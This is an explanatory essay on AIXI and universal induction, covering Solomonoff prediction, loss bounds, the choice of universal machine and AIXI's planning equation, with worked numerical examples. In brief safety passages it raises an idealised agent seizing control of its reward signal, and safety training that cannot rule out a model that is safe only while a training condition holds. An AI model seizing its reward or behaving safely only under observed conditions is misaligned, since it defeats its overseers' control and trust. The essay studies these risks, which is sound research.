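# AIXI and universal induction: what idealised reinforcement-learning agents tell us about AI safety

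## What does it mean to study intelligence in the limit?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of agents that learn and plan with no limit on computation. Its central object is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible account of its surroundings, gives shorter programs more weight, drops those that its experience contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the programs that remain. Nobody can build it, because no computer could finish the calculation. Researchers study it because they can prove theorems about what it would do, and some of them think we can learn from those theorems about very capable systems that people might build.

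Most AI research works upwards from algorithms that already run. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes starting instead from a general principle of intelligent behaviour and then looking for practical approximations. Forecasters face the same choice when they consider systems far beyond human ability. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), notes that one can extrapolate from existing systems, at the risk that later ones turn out very different, or work down from the theoretical limit. The report compares the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which constrains every combustion engine but doesn't explain how to build one. A theory of ideal agents might constrain real agents in a similar way.

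Some questions about intelligence would remain even with unlimited computation. Chess would become trivial, because a computer could search every possible game. But Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has stated precisely what those problems are. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds that an agent with unlimited computation still has to find out what kind of world it is in. It can only do so by acting, and the actions it learns most from may reduce its reward or do lasting damage.

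Leike treats AIXI as a description of strong AI that leaves out the details of learning and approximation, and rejects it as a blueprint. On that reading, a theorem about AIXI is informative about a real system to the extent that its proof relies on features they share, such as learning from experience and planning towards a goal. A theorem whose proof needs unlimited computation at a crucial step is much less informative.

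### The agent and its environment

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) illustrates the basic set-up with a coin game. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, and the environment is everything the player interacts with, here the coins and the payout. Each round contains an action (the guess), an observation (how the coins land) and a reward (say 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one). Researchers often call the observation and reward together a percept. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

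A policy is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities of actions. "Always call one head" and "keep count, and switch to calling two if the coins seem to favour heads" are both policies. Similarly, the environment maps the history and the latest action to probabilities of the next percept. For example, if the coins are fair, calling one head wins half the time and each of the other calls wins a quarter of the time.

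A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of action $a_t$ after history $h_{<t}$, and an environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of percept $e_t$ after that history and action. The probability of a whole history is the product of these terms over all its rounds.

The agent's aim is to collect reward, but "as much as possible" is ambiguous when the game has no end. Legg compares two agents. One earns 0.5 in every round. The other spends 90 rounds experimenting, at an average of 0.1, and then earns 1 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 50 to 19, and after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 919 to 500. To say which did better, one has to say how much later rewards count. The usual device is discounting, which multiplies a reward $k$ rounds ahead by $\gamma^k$, for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy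 in an environment is the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

In Legg's example, the patient agent has the higher value only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.991. Other discounting schemes are possible as long as the weights have a finite sum. Under any scheme, the designer specifies how patient the agent is rather than leaving the agent to work it out.

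In Hutter's formal version, the agent and the environment are two machines that exchange symbols, and each has a work tape that the other cannot reach. Nothing in the environment can therefore damage or rewrite the agent. This assumption causes trouble later, because no real computer has that protection.

### What textbook reinforcement learning takes for granted

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward, uses the same loop of actions and percepts. Its standard theory adds assumptions, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) describe in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* in order to remove them. The theory assumes that the agent sees the complete current state of the environment. It also assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and the agent's next action determine the probabilities of whatever follows, so the earlier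 history is irrelevant. Finally, it assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that the agent can get back from anywhere, so no mistake is permanent.

Neither assumption fits ordinary life. Leike's example against the first is a trip to the supermarket, where the shopper has to remember what is missing at home because the shelves don't show it. Against the second, he imagines a robot that drives off a cliff and is then too damaged to learn from it. This problem doesn't arise in the Atari video games on which researchers of the time tested their algorithms, because a player who loses starts again. Those algorithms learned that a state was bad by visiting it. That method fails for traps, states from which high reward can never be recovered, and these are the states an agent most needs to avoid.

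The mathematics also depends on the assumptions. One well-known bound, which Leike cites, limits how much reward a learning agent loses compared with the best policy. The bound grows with the "diameter" of the environment, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to any other. If there is a trap, some states can't be reached from others, so the diameter is infinite and the bound no longer limits the loss. And if the state is the whole history, no state ever occurs twice, so an algorithm that relies on repeat visits can't learn from them.

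Dropping both assumptions makes guarantees of optimality or convergence hard to prove, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. The theory still assumes that the environment is computable, meaning that some program could generate its probabilities. Genewein and colleagues observe that if a computer can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, as most scientists suppose, then the real world is computable in this sense. They also mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who disagrees and has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce.

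### Programs and complexity

Since the hypotheses are programs, the theory needs a measure of how simple a program-defined object is. A universal machine is a fixed computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be one. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine print $x$ and stop.

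A short program such as "print 7 a thousand times" can produce a string of a thousand sevens, and the program for a million sevens is hardly longer. But if someone tosses a coin a thousand times and records the results as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. This is because there are $2^{1000}$ possible lists but fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010) states the general result that the overwhelming majority of strings of any length are random in this sense.

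The digits of π look random but are not, because a short program can print as many of them as one likes. Legg estimates that this program would be at least ten times as long as one that prints an endless row of ones, which is still very short for an endless sequence.

The number $K(x)$ depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run a program that imitates any other, so switching machines changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant independent of $x$. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can matter a great deal for an agent with little experience. Several of the objections to AIXI start from this problem.

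No algorithm computes $K$. To rule out a short program, one would have to run it and see what it prints, and some programs run for ever without giving any sign that they will. One can approach $K(x)$ from above by finding shorter and shorter programs for $x$, but without ever knowing whether a shorter one exists. File-compression software does a crude version of this.

Environments also have a complexity, because a program can specify the probabilities that define them. A program for the coin game needs a few lines of code, while one for a simulated city would need a great many.

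### Weighing competing hypotheses

An agent that does not know its environment has to spread its belief over several candidates, and Bayes' rule determines how that belief changes with new evidence. In Legg's example, a coin is two-headed, fair or two-tailed, and each hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/3. Four tosses all come up heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those tosses, which is 1 for the two-headed coin, 1/16 for the fair coin and 0 for the two-tailed coin, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are 16/17, 1/17 and 0.

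The Bayes mixture predicts the fifth toss by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses by weight, which gives heads a probability of 33/34. Using only the leading hypothesis would give heads a probability of 1. This small difference matters because the mixture still allows for tails. If the fifth toss is tails, the two-headed hypothesis is ruled out and the fair coin takes all the weight.

The starting weights, or prior, matter most when evidence is thin. Someone who thinks that one coin in a thousand is two-headed and the rest are fair will, after the same four heads, still put only about 1.6% on a two-headed coin. After ten heads in a row this person is roughly evenly split, and after twenty is nearly certain. With enough data, different reasonable priors usually lead to similar conclusions. But no data can raise the weight of a hypothesis that starts at zero, since zero times anything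 is zero, which is why we start with a very large class of hypotheses. According to Leike, the only requirement on the class is that it contains the true environment.

For an agent, each hypothesis is a whole environment $\nu$ with a weight $w_\nu$. The mixture, which the literature writes as $\xi$, predicts the next percept by

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

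and when the percept arrives, each weight is multiplied by $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)/\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Environments that predicted the percept better than average gain weight and the others lose it. AIXI applies this to all computable environments, starting from the universal prior, which gives each one a weight of about 2 to the minus its length in bits. Its position is harder than that of someone watching a coin, because its own actions decide which evidence it gets. An agent that never opens a door collects no data on what lies behind it.

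### How the field developed

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, came up with the idea of predicting with programs. According to Hutter, he argued for a probabilistic approach while most of the field turned to logic. Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964. Over the next two years, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at program length as a measure of complexity, and Leonid Levin put much of the theory into its present form in the 1970s.

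Solomonoff's predictor forecasts observations but does not choose actions. In 2000 Hutter combined it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions when the probabilities are known, to create AIXI. His 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* collected the proofs. He and his student Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, then used the theory to define a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent's score is its value averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, so its score is not independent evidence of its merits.

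The measure has drawn criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, as a justification for the weighting. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to assess systems meant to be useful in this one.

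Confidence in AIXI itself has also fallen. Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Leike, another of his students, showed that the known optimality results were either trivial or dependent on the choice of prior, and concluded that AIXI is only a relative standard of intelligence. The current textbook, Hutter, Quarel and Catt's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out after those results. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *new intro textbook on aixi* found the textbook less optimistic about convergence than the earlier book. The textbook also adds a chapter on safety.

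### Why safety researchers took an interest

Legg wrote in 2008 that the theory had so far been used mainly to study machine superintelligence mathematically, because attempts to scale it down had not produced algorithms that mainstream researchers adopted. This use of the theory appealed to people who were worried about superintelligence.

AIXI's goal is explicit because the agent is defined as maximising expected discounted reward. For a trained neural network, any argument about what a far more capable version would do has to start with a guess about its goal. AIXI is also capable by definition. If it would seize control of its reward signal, and this does not result from an odd prior, we cannot attribute the behaviour to a lack of intelligence. Because AIXI is a formula, we can also try to prove claims about its behaviour, and the attempt often shows that a claim depends on an unstated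 assumption.

Supporters disagree about how much the model needs fixing. *new intro textbook on aixi*, written by a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of what goals, beliefs and choices are for an artificial agent), describes foundational theory as critical for safety but complains that AIXI stands outside the world it models and that reward maximisation is the wrong frame for agents. The essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* argues more optimistically that researchers should state such complaints rigorously within the theory, where many may turn out to be fixable or not to arise in practice.

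The complaint about reward is partly justified. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that frontier systems are trained mostly to predict the next piece of text, with reinforcement learning playing an important but secondary role. Partly for that reason, it extends AIXI to goals other than reward.

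## How does universal induction predict?

Solomonoff induction is the prediction component of AIXI. The predictor receives a sequence of zeros and ones, which can encode any data a computer can store. Before each new symbol, it assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. The predictor is a Bayes mixture over all programs, with the universal prior as its starting weights.

### Two definitions of the universal prior

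One definition is the weighting already described, in which each hypothesis $\nu$ starts with a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$. If $\nu(x)$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigns to a finite sequence $x$, the mixture gives $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x)$$

The other definition uses random programs instead of weighted hypotheses. A universal machine reads its program one bit at a time and can't erase its output, and each program bit is chosen by tossing a fair coin. $M(x)$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$. Any given 10-bit program comes up with probability $2^{-10}$ and any given 20-bit program with probability $2^{-20}$, so the coin tosses favour simplicity by making sequences with short programs far more likely to appear.

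The two definitions agree because the first few random bits may spell out the code for another machine, which the universal machine then imitates, using the remaining random bits as input. A code of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so $M$ is a weighted average over all machines, in which a machine with an $n$-bit code has weight $2^{-n}$. One of these machines copies its input to its output, so on random input it behaves like a fair coin. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains the general theorem in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which is that varying the universal machine in one definition and the weights in the other yields exactly the same set of predictors.

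Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more. A program that prints 1, 1 and nothing more gives probability 1 to the sequence 11, but probability 0 to both 110 and 111. Because of such programs, the mixture's probabilities that the next symbol is 0 and that it is 1 can sum to less than one. A probability assignment with this property is called a semimeasure. The mixture includes programs that stop printing because an algorithm can list all programs, but can't list exactly those that keep printing. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg replies that the sequence itself could encode that event, and treats semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity.

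### The loss bound

The usual score for a probabilistic forecast is the log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, zero for 1, and infinite for 0. Since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the total loss of $\nu$ on a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2 \nu(x)$.

The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. Writing $w_\nu$ for the weight of $\nu$, we have $\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\, \nu(x)$, and therefore

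$$-\log_2 \xi(x) - \bigl(-\log_2 \nu(x)\bigr) = \log_2 \frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis $\nu$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$, which under the universal prior is the length of the hypothesis in bits. The derivation makes no assumptions about the source of the data, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the sequence. The bound also does not grow with the amount of data. Over a million symbols, a 100-bit hypothesis can have a total loss at most 100 bits lower than the mixture's, an average of 0.0001 bits per symbol.

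Suppose that there are only three hypotheses, with invented program lengths, and that the first two symbols are 1, 1.

| Hypothesis | Length | Starting weight | Probability of 1, 1 | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 16/128 |
| Alternating, starting with 1 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/128 |

The mixture gave this sequence a probability of 17/128. "All ones" now has 16/17 of the weight and "fair coin" has 1/17, so the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 16/17 + 1/2 × 1/17 = 33/34. Legg's coin example took four heads to reach the same figures because its hypotheses started with equal weights. Here "all ones" is two bits shorter than "fair coin", so it starts with four times the weight and needs two fewer observations.

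The mixture's loss so far is $\log_2(128/17)$, or about 2.9 bits. "All ones" has lost nothing, so the mixture's excess loss is also about 2.9 bits, within the 3-bit bound. If the ones continue for ever, the mixture will lose less than 0.1 bits more. If the third symbol is a 0, only "fair coin" still fits the data. The mixture has then lost 8 bits and the coin 3, so the excess is exactly the 5 bits that the bound allows.

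### Convergence to the truth

Solomonoff proved a stronger result. If the data come from some computable distribution $\mu$, the mixture's predictions converge to those of someone who knows $\mu$. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a version of this result in which the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$ limits the expected squared distance between the two sets of probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence.

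This follows from applying the loss bound to $\mu$ itself and averaging over the data that $\mu$ produces. The expected extra loss at each step is at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared gap between the two predictions. The total extra loss is finite, so the squared gaps have a finite sum and must shrink towards zero. For a distribution with a 100-bit program, the sum is at most about 35, so we should expect at most about 3,500 predictions in an endless sequence to be off by more than 0.1.

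If the sequence has no randomness, we can count wrong guesses instead. Leike puts the number at no more than about 1.4 times the length of a program that prints the sequence. The loss bound gives a slightly tighter limit. Each wrong guess means the correct symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the loss, so there can be no more wrong guesses than bits in the program.

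These guarantees are strong for simple sources but weaken as the source gets more complicated. If the shortest program for the source is longer than all the data we will ever collect, the mixture could be wrong throughout and still satisfy the bound.

### Why no computer can do the same

Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's short version, we suppose that some computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. We then write a program that runs this predictor at each step and prints whichever symbol it rates less likely. The predictor never gives the actual symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per symbol for ever. But the sequence is computable, since its program is the predictor's code plus a few lines. The universal mixture's total loss on this sequence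 would be at most the length of that program in bits.

One could repair the predictor by adding this sequence to its hypotheses. But the repaired predictor would still be computable, so the same method would produce a new sequence that it fails to predict.

The universal mixture avoids this problem because it isn't computable. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and as the estimates of both quantities rise, their ratio can move up or down, so we can never tell how close it is to the right answer.

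Solomonoff maintained in a 2009 abstract, collected in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Sterkenburg disagrees, because a forecaster must eventually stop approximating and announce a number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. An approximation may still predict well in practice, but it lacks the guarantee that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

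### Simple according to which machine?

The program lengths in the example depended on an unstated universal machine. On another machine, "fair coin" might still take 5 bits while "all ones" took 40. With only these two hypotheses, the predictor would need to see 35 ones in a row to give them equal probability. After 30 ones, it would give "all ones" a probability of only about 3%. The theory so far rules out neither this machine nor one on which "all ones" takes 4,000 bits.

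Specialists usually reply that only results that hold for every universal machine count as predictions of the theory. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this practice and gives the example of a sequence containing only ones. As the sequence grows, the probability that the next bit is 1 approaches 1 whatever the machine. Leike also notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the limit even for terrible choices of machine. But how many ones are enough depends on the machine, and anyone who uses a predictor has finite data. Sterkenburg points out that, for a given sequence, we can choose two machines that assign it complexities as far apart as we like. If the predictor is part of an agent, a bad choice of machine may do permanent damage.

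Another reply is to insist on a "natural" machine, one without complicated strings built into it. A machine might count as natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine, but then people have to agree on which reference machine to use.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the need for a choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies such an average as a model of learning from a whole dataset rather than a single sequence. He proves that the average is itself a case of Solomonoff induction, so we still have to choose weights over machines instead of a single machine.

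*The Wrong Razor* (2026) goes further, showing that for any finite set of hypotheses and any prior that gives each of them some weight, there is a code whose lengths reproduce that prior to within a factor of two. The code gives shorter codewords to hypotheses with higher weights. Almost any preference among hypotheses can therefore be presented as a preference for simplicity.

Sterkenburg concludes that Occam's razor matters little in the theory. The proof of convergence needs every hypothesis to have a positive weight, but it holds whether or not the weights favour short programs. He also concludes that Solomonoff induction is a poor "gold standard" for machine learning, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it under some choice of universal machine and time limit. Advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions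 whether reaching that advice required so much mathematics.

He is right about convergence, but the loss bound depends on the weight given to the true hypothesis. With limited data, a predictor that gives the true hypothesis a weight of $2^{-10}$ has a much better guarantee than one that gives it $2^{-1000}$. The weights therefore matter, but the theory lacks a reason for choosing one set over another.

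### No free lunch

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, try to supply that reason. They first show that experience can't provide it. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. We have learned that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and want to know where it maps 0. Of the $19^{16}$ functions that fit these observations, exactly $19^{15}$ give each possible answer, so someone who started with equal belief in every function would have learned nothing about the answer.

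Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged, which would make the answer 0. But the function $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with remainders taken after division by 19, also fits the data, and gives 9. Because both functions fit, the data don't justify our preference for the simpler one.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple functions doesn't by itself justify preferring them, because a series of learning problems is itself a learning problem. Even after we have seen the complete solutions to a thousand problems, every solution to the next one occurs equally often among the possible continuations of the series. The same applies to evolution. In their toy model, each creature has a fixed function and survives a day only if the function gives the right output for that day's input. If the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all have functions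 that are right for those inputs. But if the initial population contained all functions equally, the survivors do no better than chance on day four.

This ambiguity also affects safety training. If a condition holds throughout training but will fail once people use the system, the training examples of safe behaviour fit the rule "be safe" and the rule "be safe while the condition holds, and dangerous otherwise" equally well. Choosing between them requires an inductive bias, meaning a preference among hypotheses that precedes the data.

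### Putting background knowledge in an oracle

Ebtekar and colleagues build on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's idea of favouring methods that are accessible to us. We mind losing to a method that we could have used, but not to a forecaster with next year's sports results written into its code, because we had no way to build that forecaster.

The accessibility of a piece of information is measured by the length of the shortest pointer to it. Someone who has never heard of *Hamlet* needs the full text. A computer with internet access needs only a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. Everything an observer already has makes up its "information vantage point".

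In the formal version, the universal machine has an extra read-only tape, the oracle, whose contents $q$ hold all of this background information. $M^q(x)$ is the probability that the machine prints something starting with $x$ when its program consists of random bits and it can consult $q$. A short program can look up a physics textbook or a pretrained model in $q$ instead of containing it. The oracle is also meant to address the problem of choosing a universal machine. If we know of a better one, $q$ contains an interpreter for it, and a program needs only a pointer to use it.

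Their Theorem 3 compares $M^q$ with a rival predictor $\mu_p$, whose program is $p$. Writing $L$ for total log loss,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c$$

Here $M^{p,q}$ is the same mixture with access to the rival's program $p$ as well as $q$, and the constant $c$ depends only on the universal machine. The fraction measures how much $M^q$ would improve on this data if it also had access to $p$. The bound holds because running $p$ takes only a short instruction once $p$ is on the tape. So $M^{p,q}$ does about as well as the rival or better, and the rival's lead over $M^q$ can't be much larger than the gain from reading $p$.

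Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 sports matches that nobody can forecast better than a coin toss, and the rival's program contains 300 of the results. $M^q$ loses about one bit on each of those 300 matches, while the rival loses nothing on them, so the rival's total loss can be about 300 bits lower. The older bound on this difference counts the entire length of the rival's program. The bound in Theorem 3 leaves out any part of the program that carries no information about the data, even a billion random digits.

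A companion theorem limits a programmer's ability to create such a rival without having seen the data. If a program of $r$ bits, with access to $q$ and unlimited coin tosses, produces $p$, then the expected information in $p$ about the data is at most about $r$ bits. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no predictor we could realistically build from what we know would do substantially better than $M^q$.

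### What Theorem 3 leaves open

The theorem compares $M^q$ with competing predictors, so it doesn't show that $M^q$ predicts well. All of them may do badly if the world has little structure accessible to us. Ebtekar and colleagues do prove a version for data from a computable source, in which $M^q$ comes close to the best possible predictor. The bound in that version is the complexity of the source given $q$, which they acknowledge may be large because what we know doesn't limit how complicated the world can be.

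The step from the theorem to "no realistic rival" also assumes that human designers are physical processes that a computer could simulate. Like the assumption that the world is computable, this is an assumption about physics, not a mathematical result.

The choice of universal machine still matters, though less than before, because the constant $c$ depends on it. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on a machine that keeps $c$ small. The layout of $q$ also matters. They point out that a library of every possible book is useless as an oracle, because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book. So the prior now depends on what the observer knows and how easily it can find it. This seems more defensible than starting from an arbitrary machine, since an observer can't choose how much it knows. It also means that two observers can reason perfectly and still disagree. And it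 doesn't settle which of the hypotheses with short programs deserve trust, a problem that returns with hypotheses that might mislead an agent on purpose.

Information in the oracle also has less influence than information in the sequence. After a long run of zeros in the sequence, a predictor gives 1 a probability close to zero as the next symbol. If the same zeros are in $q$ and a new sequence begins, it still gives 1 a substantial probability, because a program that prints 1 straight away is short. The predictor has to keep this probability on 1 to maintain its guarantee on the new sequence alone.

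$M^q$ is no more computable than the original mixture, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyse the trade-off between computing time and data. Sterkenburg's objection to the gold standard therefore still applies to any system that runs on a real computer, and whether trained neural networks have a similar bias is an empirical question. Some idealised predictors can beat $M^q$ by revising their forecasts for long enough, but the time they need grows faster than any computable function, so they matter little in practice.

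Theorem 3 applies only to log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. If the predictor instead has to name the next symbol and we count its mistakes, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which $M^q$ is wrong every time. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence, and both rules have very short programs, so the bound fails for this loss. No computable process could produce the sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a modified bound holds for other kinds of loss, but they haven't proved one. This limitation matters for agents because they have to commit to one action at a time.

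## How does AIXI choose its actions?

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that its predictions can't influence, but an agent's actions influence what it sees next. Each of the agent's hypotheses therefore has to cover what would happen after any action, including actions the agent never takes. In AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time. It must print a percept after each action before it reads the next, so later actions can't affect earlier percepts.

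AIXI's beliefs are the mixture $\xi$ over environments, in which each environment $\nu$ starts with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The mixture takes the actions as given and assigns probabilities only to percepts.

### Why the mixture does not predict actions

The policy depends only on the history, so it gives the same action probabilities whichever environment is real, and these cancel when we compare environments using Bayes' rule. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, concludes that taking an action leaves the weights of the environments unchanged. The weights can change only when the next percept arrives.

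An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can mislead itself. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates this with a game in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of players who knew where the prize was, so whenever they opened the left box, the prize was in it. The model then plays without knowing where the prize is and picks the left box at random. If it updates on this choice as it would on a recorded player's, it becomes confident that the prize is on the left, although the chance is still one half. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and recommends treating actions as interventions, so that the agent learns from the effects of an action and not from having taken it. AIXI's mixture treats actions as interventions by construction.

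*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI that runs Solomonoff induction on actions and percepts as one combined sequence, so programs gain weight for predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the variant never settles on the right predictions, even in a world where the reward always equals the action (0 or 1). AIXI's ordinary mixture contains a short program for this world, so its total log loss stays below the length of that program whatever the agent does. The action sequences that cause the variant to fail are not computable, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce one.

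### The equation

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture. In other words, it acts as if $\xi$ were the real environment and plans perfectly within it. For an agent that will run until round $m$, the action in round $t$ is

$$a_t^{*} = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl(r_t+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

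The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program $q$ that prints the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each such program adds a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The percepts before round $t$ are those the agent has received, so a program that got any of them wrong adds nothing. The percepts from round $t$ onwards belong to one possible future. The sum is therefore the total weight of the programs that fit both the past and this future. Dividing it by the weight of all programs that fit the past would give the probability of this future, but Hutter leaves this step out because it doesn't affect which action is best.

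These programs are all deterministic. A world with coin tosses appears in the sum as many programs, each containing a different list of results.

The bracket $(r_t+\cdots+r_m)$ is the total reward in one possible future. The sum over $e_m$ averages this total over the possible last percepts, and the maximum over $a_m$ selects the best last action, given everything that would have happened by then. The same two steps repeat further left for each earlier round. The calculation maximises over actions, which the agent chooses, and averages over percepts, which it doesn't control. Programs for games with dice use the same procedure, called expectimax. The calculation outputs a single action, which the agent takes. The agent then receives a real percept and starts the calculation again from the longer history.

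A program that stops printing adds no probability to any future beyond that point, so AIXI in effect treats the missing probability as a chance of receiving no more reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 per round, and the other gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If each round counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe action has a value of 1 and always taking the risky one has a value of 2/3.

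### Two worlds and two buttons

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button always gives a reward of 1 in world A and 0 in world B. The agent gives world A a probability of 0.2, and one press of the right button reveals which world it is in. There are $m$ rounds left.

If the agent never presses the right button, it earns $0.5m$. If it presses the right button first, then in world A it earns 1 in all $m$ rounds. In world B it earns nothing in the first round and goes back to the left button for the other $m-1$. The expected total is

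$$0.2\,m + 0.8 \times 0.5\,(m-1) = 0.6m - 0.4$$

This is larger than $0.5m$ only if $m$ is greater than 4. With three rounds left, trying the right button gives 1.4 and ignoring it gives 1.5. With five rounds left, the totals are 2.6 and 2.5, and with a hundred they are 59.6 and 50. If the agent is going to try the button, it should do so immediately, because each round of delay lowers the total by 0.1.

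The calculation includes no bonus for exploration. A single press of the right button has an expected reward of 0.2, against 0.5 for the left, but it can still be the better choice because the agent can base its later presses on what it learns from the first. This is why the equation alternates between maximising and averaging. If the agent had to fix all its presses in advance, each press of the right button would lower the expected total by 0.3, so it would never explore.

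How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the prior. If world A has probability $p$, trying the button is worthwhile only when $m$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$. If $p$ is one in a million, this threshold is almost a million rounds. Under the universal prior, each extra bit in the program for world A roughly doubles the number of rounds needed. The possible damage from exploring also matters. If world B were a trap in which pressing the right button ended all reward, trying it would be worth $0.2m$, and AIXI would not press it, no matter how long the horizon was.

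Many practical algorithms explore by a separate rule instead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines a universal agent that predicts the total reward following each action without modelling the environment. Because the agent doesn't plan, Kim and Lee have it take a random action at a fixed rate. At a rate of 10%, it would press the right button in 5% of rounds for ever, even after learning that the button gives no reward. But random exploration does provide long-run guarantees that AIXI lacks. Another common rule is a bonus for novelty, which could keep an agent watching random static, since static is always new. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

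### How far ahead to plan

A discount can replace the fixed number of rounds $m$. In the button example, with a discount of $\gamma$ per round, the right button is worth trying if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.75. *Universal Intelligence* defines the effective horizon of such an agent as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 4 rounds at this threshold, the same figure as before. Kim and Lee use a stricter definition, the number of rounds after which the remaining rewards can add no more than a chosen amount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rewards from 459 rounds ahead onwards add at most 1% of the largest possible value.

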